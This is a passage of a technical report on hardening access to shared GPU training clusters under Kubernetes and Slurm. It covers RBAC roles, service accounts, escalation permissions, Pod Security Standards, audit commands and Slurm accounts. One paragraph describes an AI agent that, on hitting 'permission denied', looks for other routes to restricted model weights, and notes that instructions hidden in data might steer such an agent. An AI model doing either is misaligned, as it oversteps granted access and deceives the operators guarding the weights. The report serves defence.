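# Access control on shared GPU training clusters under Kubernetes and Slurm

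## What a shared GPU training cluster is and what has to be protected on it

A GPU training cluster is a group of servers, joined by a fast network, that an organisation uses to train and test AI models. Each server, called a node, typically holds several graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. A job is any program that a user submits to the cluster. One large training job may occupy hundreds of GPUs for weeks while dozens of smaller experiments each need a few GPUs for an hour, so a program called the scheduler decides where and when each job runs.

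The usual schedulers are Slurm and Kubernetes. Slurm comes from scientific supercomputing, where users queue for time on a fixed set of machines. Kubernetes comes from cloud computing and runs containers, which are packaged programs that share a node's operating-system kernel and rely on it to keep them apart. Some sites run both. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement on Isambard-AI, a British national machine for AI research, where Slurm runs the largest jobs and Kubernetes handles work such as analysing medical data or hosting a model that many people query.

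The most valuable files on a training cluster are often those that hold a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run. It contains the weights and usually the optimizer's data, which are running averages that the training algorithm needs to resume. Training jobs save checkpoints repeatedly, so the disk holds many copies of a model from different stages of training. A thief who copies a checkpoint leaves the original in place, and the owner cannot recall the copy. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) include protecting AI models among the reasons for securing such systems, in guidance that adapts 60 security controls from the general catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

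### An example cluster, and why people share it

The rest of this report uses an invented cluster as its example. The cluster has 128 nodes with eight GPUs each, 1,024 GPUs in all, and 200 people have accounts on it. Twelve of them work on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Another 30 evaluate models, 143 do other research, and 15 are operators who keep the machines running. One model on the cluster is restricted. It has 400 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and the official access list for those weights names only the 12 people in pretraining.

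At two bytes per parameter, a common format, those weights take up 800 GB, which is manageable on hardware like this. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small GPU cluster at the University of Graz loaded 140 GB from shared storage onto a GPU node in about five seconds. At that speed, the restricted model would load in about half a minute. Some of the Graz GPUs have 141 GB of memory each. Eight GPUs of that size could hold all 800 GB, so a person would need only one node out of the 128 to run the model.

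The 200 people share one machine despite their different needs mostly because GPUs are too expensive to leave idle. If the operators permanently gave the evaluation team 20 nodes, those 160 GPUs would do nothing between rounds of evaluation while other teams' jobs sat in the queue. *AI Factories* (Garcia Lopez, Barcelona Pons and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to supercomputers that split their GPUs into a Slurm pool and a separate cloud pool, since neither pool can use the other's spare capacity. Projects also start, grow and end, and people move between them, faster than anyone can buy hardware. The Graz team nevertheless accepted lower peak utilization to give its users prioritized access, a trade-off that would be harder to accept on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs.

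### The parts of a cluster

NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024) divides a system of this kind into four zones, and the division works for AI clusters too.

Users enter the cluster through the access zone. It contains login nodes, which are shared machines where users edit code and submit jobs, and often data transfer nodes for moving files in and out. It is the only one of the four zones with a direct connection to outside networks.

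The GPU nodes make up the computing zone. A fast network such as InfiniBand or Slingshot connects them and gets much of its speed by letting one node read and write another's memory directly. That traffic can bypass the kernel, and NIST points out that it then loses the kernel's protections. Watson and colleagues had to deal with this on Isambard-AI because the ordinary network rules in Kubernetes do not cover direct-memory traffic.

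Datasets and checkpoints are stored in the storage zone, on a filesystem that every GPU node mounts so that a job finds the same files wherever it runs. For most of these filesystems, the operating system of the node that mounts the filesystem decides who may read a file, not the storage servers. As a result, according to NIST, a rogue machine that manages to mount the filesystem has complete control of all the data on it. Weights also leave the storage zone. Some clusters have burst buffers, fast caches that may sit inside the GPU nodes and fetch data before a job starts. A finished job can also leave data in a node's memory and in its GPUs.

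The last zone is the management zone, which holds the control plane. The control plane is the set of central services that store the cluster's state and assign work to machines. Ordinary users have no reason to log in to this zone.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that person or program may do. Failures in each need different fixes, because stricter file permissions don't stop someone from logging in with a stolen password, and stronger passwords don't correct permissions that are too broad.

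Different systems often handle user identity and GPU allocation. On the Graz cluster, Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues use a central identity service for logins and group memberships. Other software turns its records into Linux accounts on the nodes, and Slurm allocates GPUs to those accounts. When someone leaves, administrators can remove her from the identity service, but they have to deal with her running jobs, files and keys separately.

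### One training job under Slurm

When a researcher on the pretraining team logs in to a login node, Linux identifies her by a numeric user ID and the numeric IDs of her groups. The *Quick Start Administrator Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, says these IDs must match across the whole cluster.

She runs sbatch with a script and a request, say for 64 nodes in the pretraining partition. A partition is a named set of nodes with its own rules on who may submit jobs and for how long. A credential sent with the request contains her user ID and group ID. By default, a program called MUNGE authenticates messages between Slurm's parts, using a secret key that every node holds. Some sites let people submit jobs from their own workstations, and SchedMD warns that a user with root on such a workstation could obtain the key and run jobs as root on the cluster. Root is the Linux administrator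 identity, which can bypass ordinary file permissions on its machine.

The request arrives at slurmctld, Slurm's central manager, which should run under a service account without root privileges. According to SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide*, slurmctld first calls any submission plugins the site has installed, which may alter the request. It then checks that the partition and limits are valid for this user, and either picks nodes or queues the job.

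A second program, slurmd, runs on every GPU node and waits for work. It has to run as root because it starts processes for every user. Before the researcher's code starts, slurmd can run a preparation script called the prolog, and SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide* lists root as the usual user for this script too. Then slurmd starts a helper, slurmstepd, which sets up the job, switches to the researcher's user ID and launches her program.

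So the training code runs as her, on 64 nodes and 512 GPUs. When it saves a checkpoint, the node's kernel checks her user ID and groups against the directory's permissions. The new file belongs to her, and her settings largely determine who else can open it. When the job ends, slurmd kills any processes still running and runs a clean-up script, the epilog, normally as root again.

### The same job under Kubernetes

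Under Kubernetes, the researcher may not need a Linux account on the cluster. She sends a description of the job to the API server, the part of the control plane that receives every request. The server first authenticates her, for instance by a certificate or a token. Kubernetes has no User object and stores no information about people, so her name is only a string taken from the certificate or an outside login system.

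Next, the cluster checks whether her username is authorized to create jobs in this namespace, a named division of the cluster to which operators can attach permissions and quotas. Authorization commonly uses role-based access control (RBAC), which grants permission for listed actions on listed kinds of object. Admission policies then check the content of the request and can change or reject it, but they do not apply to read-only requests.

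If the API server accepts the request, it writes the job to etcd, the cluster's database, and the work no longer runs under the researcher's name. A controller, one of the Kubernetes control-plane programs, creates the job's pods. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes schedules and consists of one or more containers placed together on a node. The scheduler assigns each pod to a node, where the kubelet, an agent that normally runs as root, makes sure the containers start.

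The training code now has two identities, and neither is necessarily the researcher's. When it calls the API server, it acts as a service account, which is an identity for programs. If the pod's author doesn't specify a service account, the pod gets the default one for its namespace, as Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains. By default, Kubernetes also gives the pod that account's credentials. When the code opens a file, access usually depends on its Linux user ID, which comes from the container image or the job description. If neither sets one, the code runs as root inside its container. Two researchers' pods can therefore save checkpoints under the same user ID, in which case the owner recorded on the file no longer identifies a person.

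Slurm sites can lose track of individual users in a similar way once they start serving models. In Graz, a researcher's own containers run under that researcher's account, but the model servers all run as Slurm jobs under one trusted service account. Researchers query these servers over the web with a key, and Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues report that this web interface is their most used. People can therefore use a model without permission to open its files.

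### Four powers that are easy to confuse

Access to the cluster covers at least four separate powers: submitting a job, administering the scheduler, being root on a node, and reading a file.

Submitting a job means running code of one's choice on a GPU node. SchedMD's *Overview* compares slurmd to a remote shell, which is the right way to think about it for security purposes. Code run under Slurm can do whatever its submitter can do, but under Kubernetes it can often do more. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that anyone allowed to create pods in a namespace can, in effect, use its secrets, storage volumes and service accounts.

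A scheduler administrator sets partitions, priorities and limits, and can cancel other people's jobs. The role doesn't formally include the right to read anyone's files, but an administrator who can edit Slurm's configuration may be able to read them by choosing the prolog script, which runs as root on the GPU nodes.

Someone with root on a node can bypass file permissions on that machine and take on any other user's ID. Because the storage relies on each node to enforce permissions, the damage can extend beyond that machine. NIST warns that, depending on configuration, root on one compute node may be equivalent to root on every system in the cluster. Under Slurm with MUNGE, the node also has a copy of the shared key.

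The official access list covers permission to read files. A person can have that permission without being able to submit a job, for example through a data transfer node. The problem on the example cluster is that people who can submit jobs may be able to read the restricted model's weights without being on the list. Suppose the 30 evaluators, who are not on it, have to test the model. If their jobs load the weights under their own user IDs, the file permissions must let those user IDs read the weights, and a program that can read 800 GB into GPU memory can also write it to another directory. The 15 operators don't need to be on the list either if they have root. Effective access is everything an identity can reach, directly or by using permissions it holds to act as something else. Here, it clearly extends to more than 12 people, but finding out how many more requires a proper count.

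### Who might misuse it

Insiders are the first threat to consider, though most of them mean no harm. NIST distinguishes malicious insiders from those who cause damage as a side effect of normal work. On the example cluster, the second kind might be a pretraining researcher who opens a checkpoint directory to everyone so that a colleague can debug a script that afternoon, then forgets to close it. A malicious insider could find that directory a month later without violating any filesystem permissions.

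An outsider who steals an account gains an insider's access. NIST lists password guessing and session hijacking among the threats to login nodes and recommends multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. This helps protect the login itself, but an attacker who takes over a session afterward still has the victim's permissions. The attacker does not need one of the 12 accounts on the list if another account has the same effective access.

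Researchers can also bring in hostile code with the software they install. Very few write a training program from scratch, and the packages they use bring in others. NIST gives the example of rminer, a data-mining package with 150 dependencies. Each package runs with the permissions of the job that loads it, so a hostile one in a pretraining job can read the restricted weights without a stolen password. Containers can make such a package harder to find, because some auditing tools cannot inspect what is inside them.

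NIST did not include AI agents in its 2024 account of threats, but a cluster operator now has to plan for them. An agent here is a language model that writes code, submits jobs and reacts to the results without waiting for a person. If it works through a researcher's account, the scheduler and the filesystem treat its jobs as the researcher's. Even without bad intent, an agent told to get an evaluation working may respond to a "permission denied" error by looking for another route to the file, and it can try many routes overnight. Instructions hidden in a dataset or a web page might also steer it. An operator can reduce these risks by giving the agent its own identity with fewer permissions than the researcher has, but only if the jobs it submits run under that identity too. Under Kubernetes, someone has to set that up deliberately.

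## Setting up Kubernetes namespaces and roles for research teams

A new Kubernetes cluster rejects any request that no rule allows, which at first means nearly every request. The operators of the example cluster add permissions until 200 people can do their work. They will have the least to redo if they decide on the groups first, then the namespaces, then the roles and the bindings that attach roles to groups, and finally the identities that jobs run under.

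### Groups from the identity provider

When a researcher logs in, the API server receives her username and group names from the organisation's identity provider. RBAC can grant permissions to either, but groups are nearly always the better choice. If one of the 30 evaluators changes teams, somebody edits her membership in the identity provider, and her Kubernetes permissions change when her login token next expires, without anyone having to search the cluster for grants in her name. Grants to individuals also tend to remain after the person leaves the organisation. The Kubernetes good-practice guide notes that an attacker who can register an account under a deleted user's name inherits any permissions still granted to that name.

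The example cluster needs a group for pretraining, one for evaluation, one for the operators, and one for each project among the other 143 researchers. It should also have a separate group for the restricted weights, even though that group currently has the same 12 members as the pretraining group. Someone will eventually join pretraining to do work that doesn't require the weights, such as fixing a data loader.

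Group names are plain strings, but Kubernetes reserves those starting with `system:`, and *Using RBAC Authorization* cautions administrators against creating such names by accident. The worst accident would be an outside group named `system:masters`, whose members can do anything on the cluster. Operators can prevent this by configuring the API server to add a prefix to every outside name, so that the evaluation group becomes `oidc:evaluation`. The prefix does not restrict the people who can edit groups in the identity provider, often an IT help desk. They can give anyone access to the cluster, including themselves, so they belong in any count of effective access.

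### Dividing the cluster into namespaces

Most objects that researchers work with belong to a namespace, including jobs, pods, service accounts and Secrets (which store passwords, keys and tokens). Operators usually create separate namespaces for different teams, projects or levels of data sensitivity.

Giving each team one namespace takes the least work. The evaluators get one quota and one set of permissions, and everyone knows where their jobs are. But a team rarely does all its work at one level of trust. The evaluators test both the restricted model and models that anyone can download, so a package someone installed for a public benchmark would run in the namespace that holds the credentials for the restricted model.

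Giving each project its own namespace suits research because projects end. Operators can then delete the namespace, which also removes its Secrets, service accounts and permissions. The drawback is upkeep. If the 143 other researchers work on 25 projects, operators have to maintain 25 sets of permissions and quotas, which is only manageable if a template creates them.

The argument for dividing namespaces by sensitivity is that protection inside a namespace is weak. The Kubernetes guide advises administrators to assume this and to separate resources that need different levels of trust. In an interview for KubeFM's *Kubernetes Security for Regulated AI Workloads* (2026), Andrew Martin, who runs the security firm ControlPlane, describes a constant friction between drawing namespaces for application design and drawing them for security.

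When these considerations conflict, sensitivity should win, with teams and projects as subdivisions inside each level. On the example cluster that gives:

| Namespace | Who submits jobs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `pretrain-restricted` | 12 pretraining researchers | Training runs of the restricted model |
| `eval-restricted` | 30 evaluators | Tests of the restricted model |
| `eval-open` | 30 evaluators | Tests of all other models |
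| `proj-...` (25 of them) | Members of each project | Other research |
| `platform` | 15 operators | GPU, storage and monitoring add-ons |

A separate namespace for the evaluators would prevent their jobs from mounting the volume that the training run writes to or using the pretraining team's credentials, neither of which they need to test the restricted model. Testing inside `pretrain-restricted`, where the checkpoints already are, would be simpler but would allow both.

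Namespaces divide the objects in the Kubernetes API but little else. Martin notes, for example, that nodes do not belong to namespaces, so pods from `eval-open` and `pretrain-restricted` can run on the same machine unless the operators prevent it.

Bugs can also let users act outside their namespace. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026* (2026) describes CVE-2026-2270, a flaw in the controller for StatefulSets, which are meant for long-running services such as databases. A user who could write StatefulSets and their revision records in one namespace could get a pod created in another. Upgrading to version 1.34.12, 1.35.9, 1.36.5 or 1.37.1 fixes the flaw. A team that only runs batch jobs doesn't need write access to StatefulSets, and users without that access could not exploit the flaw.

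Users who can write Endpoints or EndpointSlices, the objects that list the network addresses behind a service, can direct outside traffic to pods in other namespaces. Kubernetes' *Reconciling the Past* (2026) explains that this older flaw will remain because many networking tools depend on the behaviour, and recommends restricting who can write those objects. Clusters created with v1.22 or later leave that permission out of the default roles. Clusters created earlier keep it even after an upgrade, so their operators should check those roles.

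Add-ons are probably the larger worry. Many are Operators, programs that watch for requests in every namespace and carry them out with their own, much broader permissions. If a request in one namespace can name an object in another, and the Operator doesn't check that the user is allowed to access it, the Operator fetches the object on the user's behalf. *Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025), a large-scale survey of this problem, reports that over 14% of the Operators it examined were potentially vulnerable, though developers had confirmed only eight cases when the paper was submitted. Disclosing the problems led to seven CVEs, with Red Hat and NVIDIA among the affected vendors. A GPU cluster is likely to run several such add-ons, and each one with rights in every namespace deserves the same scrutiny as an administrator's account.

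### The four RBAC objects

A Role lists permissions that apply within one namespace. A ClusterRole also lists permissions but belongs to no namespace, so it can cover cluster-level resources such as nodes.

A Role or ClusterRole has no effect until a binding grants it to someone. A RoleBinding grants permissions within its own namespace, while a ClusterRoleBinding grants them in every namespace, including those created later. A RoleBinding can also refer to a ClusterRole, but the permissions still apply only in the RoleBinding's namespace. This combination is useful for research teams because the operators can write a role once as a ClusterRole and bind it separately in each of the 25 project namespaces.

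RBAC rules can only grant permissions, not deny them. An evaluator who belongs to three groups therefore has every permission granted to any of them, and operators cannot write a rule for "all researchers except evaluators". To remove a permission, operators must find every binding that grants it, because a broad binding from two years ago still applies however many narrower ones they have added since.

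Kubernetes comes with general-purpose roles called `view`, `edit` and `admin`, but `edit` may give a research team more access than intended. According to the Kubernetes documentation, anyone with `edit` can read Secrets and run pods as any service account in the namespace. The `admin` role also lets its holder create roles and bindings there, so a team lead who has it in `eval-restricted` can give someone from another project access to that namespace. Kubernetes assembles these default roles from smaller roles that have a particular label, so an add-on that installs its own labelled role can widen `edit` for everyone who already has it.

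### A role for the evaluation team

The evaluators need to submit jobs, see whether they are running, read their output and cancel them. This Role and RoleBinding allow that and nothing more:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: eval-restricted
  name: evaluator
rules:
- apiGroups: ["batch"]
  resources: ["jobs"]
  verbs: ["create", "get", "list", "watch", "delete"]
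- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  namespace: eval-restricted
  name: evaluators
subjects:
- kind: Group
  name: oidc:evaluation
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
roleRef:
  kind: Role
  name: evaluator
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
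```

The `apiVersion` and `kind` lines identify the type of object, and `metadata` gives its name and the namespace where the permissions apply. Each rule combines API groups, resources and verbs. An API group is a family of object types. Jobs belong to the `batch` group, and pods belong to the core group, which Kubernetes writes as an empty string.

The rule for Jobs lets an evaluator submit a job, look up one job (`get`), see all of them (`list`), follow changes (`watch`) and cancel (`delete`). It leaves out `update` and `patch`, so an evaluator who made a mistake has to delete the job and submit it again. RBAC doesn't track who owns an object, so any of the 30 evaluators can cancel a colleague's job. A rule can name particular objects in its `resourceNames` field, but this can't restrict job creation, because a new object's name may not be available when the API server checks the permission.

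The pods rule lets evaluators see where a job is running, and events show why a job is not running. Logs have a separate rule because reading them requires only `get`. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* recommends drafting a separate rule for each verb on each resource, then merging the rules whose verbs match.

In the binding, `subjects` lists who receives the role and `roleRef` identifies the role. Kubernetes does not allow changes to `roleRef` after the binding is created. To attach a different role, an operator has to delete the binding and write a new one, which gives them a reason to review the list of members.

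Evaluators will soon ask for `pods/exec`, which is convenient for debugging because it opens a command line inside a running pod. It also gives them access to whatever that pod has, including mounted files and loaded data. Granting it is reasonable in `eval-open`. In `eval-restricted` it would let one evaluator run commands inside another's job, and in `pretrain-restricted` it amounts to access to the weights.

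### What permission to create a pod includes

The evaluator role has no rule for Secrets, so the API server rejects an evaluator's request to read one. Suppose `eval-restricted` contains a Secret called `results-bucket`, which holds the key to the storage for evaluation results. An evaluator can still get the key by submitting a Job whose pod mounts `results-bucket` as a file and runs a program that reads it.

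Anyone who can submit a Job in a namespace can use its volumes, configuration data and service accounts, even if their role lacks the `create` permission on pods, because the Job controller creates the pods for them.

The contents of a namespace therefore matter at least as much as the wording of its roles. Before putting anything into `eval-restricted`, an operator should ask whether all 30 evaluators may have it. They could have a read-only key for the evaluation datasets, but not an administrator's password for the storage system, no matter how few pods are supposed to use it. The operator should ask the same about any volume that holds checkpoints, and can't rely on the official access list for the answer.

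### A service account for each workload

If an operator grants a permission to a namespace's `default` service account to get one tool working, every pod in that namespace that doesn't specify another account gets the permission too. The Kubernetes documentation ranks the options for granting permissions from safest to least safe: to an account for one application, to `default`, to all accounts in a namespace, and to all accounts in the cluster.

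Most evaluation code never calls the Kubernetes API. It reads a model, runs tests and writes results. Its account can therefore have no permissions and no token:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ServiceAccount
metadata:
  namespace: eval-restricted
  name: eval-runner
automountServiceAccountToken: false
```

The last line stops Kubernetes from placing a token in each pod. A pod's author can override this setting, but the token is of little use if its account has no permissions.

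Some workloads need the API. A tool that launches 200 variations of an evaluation has to create Jobs, so it needs a service account with that permission. If the operators create the account in `eval-restricted`, any evaluator can start a pod that runs as the tool. The operators can prevent this by creating the account in `platform` and binding it to a role in `eval-restricted`, because a RoleBinding can name a service account from another namespace. The tool can then create Jobs for the evaluators without letting them run pods under its account.

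An AI agent that submits jobs should also have its own account, kept in a namespace where nobody else submits pods and bound to a narrow role in `eval-open`. The audit log will then show the agent's requests under its own name. The agent's jobs, like anyone else's, can still use whatever `eval-open` contains.

The kubelet regularly replaces the service-account token that Kubernetes mounts in a pod, and the token stops working once the pod is gone. An older form of token is stored in a Secret and never expires. Scripts and notebooks outside the cluster often depend on the older form because they were set up years ago and still work. `kubectl create token` issues a token with a time limit, which a script can renew.

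Anyone who has the key that signs service account tokens can forge one for any service account. Sites used to have to keep this key with the API server. In v1.36, released in April, Kubernetes (2026) made external signing a stable feature, so sites can now keep the key in a separate key-management system.

### Permissions that lead to more permissions

A few permissions let their holder obtain others. They look unremarkable in a long role and deserve a search of their own.

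Several Kubernetes permissions let the holder obtain someone else's credentials. The obvious one is permission to read Secrets. According to the Kubernetes guide, `list` and `watch` also reveal the contents of Secrets, though people sometimes grant `list` believing it shows only names. Permission to `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` lets the holder issue tokens for existing service accounts. A person who can both request and approve client certificates can make one under any name, including the names of Kubernetes' own components.

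The verb `impersonate` lets one user act as another. Operators can use it to avoid accidents by working from a low-privilege account and impersonating a more privileged one only when a task requires it. For years, a support tool that could impersonate a user could do everything that user could. With constrained impersonation, which Kubernetes moved to beta in v1.36, the tool needs one permission to impersonate the user and another for each kind of action it performs as that user. Old impersonation rules still work, so operators have to find and replace them. The feature may stay in beta for some time. Bisi (2026), in *Kubernetes Security*, found it still in beta in December, with its tracking issue marked "rotten" after a long period without activity.

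Other permissions let the holder bypass Kubernetes' limits on granting access. Kubernetes normally stops people from writing a role that contains permissions they lack, or binding such a role to anybody. The verb `escalate` removes the first restriction, and `bind` removes the second. Only `bind` has a sensible everyday use, because `resourceNames` can limit it to specific roles. For example, the operators could allow the head of a project to bind only the role `project-member`, and only in that project's namespace. Google Cloud advises against giving service accounts either verb, or any permission to create or change roles.

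Permission to edit a Namespace object is also sensitive. Labels on the namespace often determine which security policies apply to its pods, so a person who can change the labels can relax the policies.

A PersistentVolume is the cluster's record of a piece of storage. Anyone who can create one can point it at a directory on a node's own disk, or at any path on a network filesystem that the nodes can reach. Researchers only need permission to create PersistentVolumeClaims, which request storage of a type the operators have already approved.

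The other is `nodes/proxy`, which gives access to the kubelet's interface on each node and lets the holder run commands in every pod there. Neither the audit log nor admission control covers those commands. The `get` verb alone is enough, because a command session can begin with a GET request. Monitoring tools have often required this permission just to list a node's pods or check its health. Kubernetes v1.36 made narrower permissions for these uses stable, including `nodes/pods` and `nodes/healthz`, so operators can now refuse `nodes/proxy` to monitoring tools that support the narrower permissions.

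Membership of `system:masters` is the broadest grant, because members skip RBAC checks entirely and removing a binding doesn't reduce their access. An administrator needs a credential with this membership to set up the first roles. After that, the credential belongs in a safe for emergencies. For daily work, most of the 15 operators can use a ClusterRole that covers their tasks, and the few who need full control can get it through a binding that can be deleted later. In the KubeFM interview, Martin describes emergency access as a temporary step-up through the identity provider, after which the team rebuilds every machine that the emergency work touched.

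### What RBAC cannot express

When an evaluator submits a Job, RBAC checks her identity, her groups, the requested action, the type of object and the namespace. The Kubernetes authorization documentation lists the attributes reviewed, and the Job's contents are not among them. RBAC therefore treats a Job that runs a small Python script the same as one that mounts the node's entire disk.

Admission policies do check the contents. This one requires pods to run as `eval-runner`:

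```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: eval-service-account
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  validations:
  - expression: "object.spec.serviceAccountName == 'eval-runner'"
    message: "Evaluation pods must run as eval-runner."
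```

A second object, a ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding, applies the policy to `eval-restricted` and makes the API server reject violations. The policy checks pods instead of Jobs, so it works no matter what kind of object created the pod. But the API server accepts a faulty Job and then rejects its pods, leaving the evaluator with a Job that never starts. A similar rule on Jobs would show her the error immediately.

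Keeping a Secret in another namespace is easier to get right than writing a policy that forbids pods to use it, because the policy would have to cover every route: Secret volumes, projected volumes, and environment variables in each type of container.

Sites used to run a separate web service, called a webhook, for policies that change requests, and whoever controlled the webhook could read every object sent to it. Since Kubernetes v1.36, the API server can apply these changes itself. Bisi says this also prevents pods from going unmodified because a webhook is down.

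An operator with enough permissions can delete a policy stored in the Kubernetes API. In v1.37, the API server can also load policies from files on its disk, a feature that reached beta in August 2026 (Kubernetes, 2026). It applies these policies from the moment it starts and can use them to protect the other policies from modification. This is worth having on a cluster with 15 operators, because changing the files requires access to the control-plane machines.

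### The three Pod Security Standards

Nobody has to write the basic policies from scratch. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three levels. The level called Privileged has no restrictions, Baseline blocks the known ways for a pod to gain privileges, and Restricted follows current advice on hardening at the cost of some compatibility. These are the differences that matter most on a training cluster:

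| A pod may... | Privileged | Baseline | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a privileged container, which turns off most isolation | Yes | No | No |
| Mount directories from the node | Yes | No | No |
| Use the node's network or see its processes | Yes | No | No |
| Run as root inside its container | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gain privileges after it starts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Add Linux capabilities (separate pieces of root's power) | Any | 13 listed ones | `NET_BIND_SERVICE` only |
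| Mount Secrets and volume claims from its namespace | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Research namespaces should use Restricted where the software allows it and Baseline otherwise. The difference matters with shared storage because the 13 capabilities that Baseline permits include `DAC_OVERRIDE`, which bypasses ordinary file permissions.

The Restricted Pod Security Standard forbids pods from running as user ID 0 (root), but it allows any other user ID and doesn't limit which extra Linux groups a pod can join. If a namespace has a volume on a filesystem that decides access by numeric IDs, a pod there can declare the ID of a pretraining researcher, or of the group that may read the weights, and get the same access to that volume.

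Sites that rely on numeric IDs therefore need an additional policy that sets them. The identity provider can send each researcher's numeric ID along with her username, and the policy can write that ID into her Job, overriding any IDs and groups she set, including those on individual containers. The policy has to act on the Job because the Job controller creates the pod, so the pod request reaches the API server under the controller's name instead of the researcher's. Any other object that creates pods would need the same policy, which is another reason for the evaluator role to allow only Jobs.

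Labels on a namespace set its Pod Security level. *Lesson in Kubelings*, a Kubernetes tutorial from iximiuz Labs, recommends starting with the `warn` and `audit` labels, which report violations without blocking anything, and adding `enforce` after fixing the violations. A namespace with no label has no Pod Security restrictions, so the tutorial also advises setting a default level for the whole cluster.

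GPU and storage add-ons usually can't meet even Baseline, because they need access to host directories and many need privileged containers. A driver installer loads a module into the node's kernel. The plugin that reports a node's GPU count to Kubernetes communicates with the kubelet through a file in a host directory, and a storage driver mounts filesystems on the node for pods to use. These add-ons should run in `platform`, with that namespace set to Privileged. Only operators should be able to create pods there, because anyone who can create a privileged pod can easily get root on a node.

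Training jobs occasionally need an exemption as well. Fast direct-memory networking often requires the capability `IPC_LOCK`, which lets a program keep its memory from moving, and Baseline does not include it. Kubernetes deliberately has no level between Baseline and Privileged, so sites have to handle such cases themselves. It is better to set `pretrain-restricted` to Privileged and add a custom admission policy that permits `IPC_LOCK` and repeats the rest of Baseline's restrictions, because Privileged alone would also allow everything else in the table.

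### Common mistakes and how to find them

Wildcards are the easiest mistake to make. A rule with `*` for resources covers every type of object in its API groups, including types that an add-on introduces next year. This command lists the roles that have a wildcard for resources or verbs:

```bash
kubectl get roles,clusterroles -A -o json | jq -r '.items[]
  | select(any(.rules[]?; ((.resources // []) + (.verbs // [])) | index("*")))
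  | [.kind, .metadata.namespace, .metadata.name] | @tsv'
```

The output will include `cluster-admin` and some of Kubernetes' own `system:` roles, which operators should leave alone. Any other role in the list needs an explanation from whoever installed it.

To find workloads that share the default service account, list every pod with its account:

```bash
kubectl get pods -A -o custom-columns=\
NS:.metadata.namespace,POD:.metadata.name,SA:.spec.serviceAccountName
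```

Pods can safely use a namespace's `default` service account as long as that account has no permissions. `kubectl auth can-i --list -n eval-open --as=system:serviceaccount:eval-open:default` lists its permissions in the `eval-open` namespace, and replacing both instances of `eval-open` checks another namespace.

A cluster-wide role binding caused a serious flaw in Red Hat's OpenShift AI, a platform on which data scientists run notebooks and training jobs. By default, the platform bound a role for submitting batch jobs to `system:authenticated`, the group of all logged-in users. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a user could schedule a job that stole a service account's token, move on to more powerful accounts, and eventually gain root access to the control-plane machines. Versions 2.16, 2.19, 2.21 and 2.22 were vulnerable.

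Red Hat's first advice was to delete the binding and grant job creation only to those who need it. A later workaround kept a binding but attached it to a group that doesn't exist, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-10725* stresses that the name must match no real group and that administrators should remove the binding after updating. Operators can look for similar bindings with:

```bash
kubectl get clusterrolebindings -o json | jq -r '.items[]
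  | select(any(.subjects[]?; .name
      | test("^system:(anonymous|unauthenticated|authenticated)$")))
  | .metadata.name'
```

According to Google Cloud, only `system:basic-user`, `system:discovery` and `system:public-info-viewer` should appear in this search. The check is especially urgent on Google's Kubernetes service, where `system:authenticated` includes anyone with a Gmail account. The search won't show a tool's service account, so it is worth reading the full list of ClusterRoleBindings after installing anything.

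Permanent tokens are simple to find, because the Secrets that hold them have their own type:

```bash
kubectl get secrets -A --field-selector type=kubernetes.io/service-account-token
```

Deleting such a Secret disables its token and breaks any script that still uses it. Finding those scripts first takes longer but helps avoid unexpected failures.

`kubectl auth can-i` is a popular way to check whether a group can read Secrets, but it can mislead because it covers only direct requests to the API server. With the role above, `kubectl auth can-i get secrets -n eval-restricted --as=test --as-group=oidc:evaluation` returns "no", even though any evaluator can still mount the `results-bucket` Secret in a job.

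## Setting up Slurm accounts, partitions and login to compute nodes

Slurm keeps its permissions in a database, which holds records about people and teams, and in a text file called `slurm.conf`, which describes the nodes and partitions. By default, Slurm's controller, `slurmctld`, accepts jobs from people who have no record in the database and lets anyone use any partition. The operators of the example cluster therefore have to write the records, make the controller enforce them, and then restrict the partitions.

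### Accounts, users and associations

A Slurm account is a group in the database to which operators attach users, limits and usage, much like a budget code. A researcher logs in with her Linux username, not the Slurm account, and names the account when she submits a job.

An association is the record that connects a user to an account. Each association joins a cluster, an account, a user and optionally a partition, according to SchedMD's manual for *sacctmgr*, the command that edits the accounting database. Ana, a pretraining researcher who also helps with a vision project, would have two associations, one for each project's account.

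A Slurm association that doesn't name a partition is valid in all partitions. Slurm can't add a partition to an existing association, so to confine a contractor to one partition, an operator has to create a new association that names it and then delete the old one. Otherwise, the contractor can still use the old association in the other partitions.

Accounts form a tree, and the account at the top is called `root`. It has nothing to do with the Linux user of that name. A new account becomes a child of `root` unless the operator names another parent. These commands create the main accounts for the example cluster, one of the 25 project accounts, and two users:

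```bash
sacctmgr -i add account pretrain description="Pretraining" organization=lab
sacctmgr -i add account eval description="Evaluation" organization=lab
sacctmgr -i add account research description="Other research" organization=lab
sacctmgr -i add account proj-vision parent=research description="Vision" organization=lab

sacctmgr -i add user ana account=pretrain defaultaccount=pretrain
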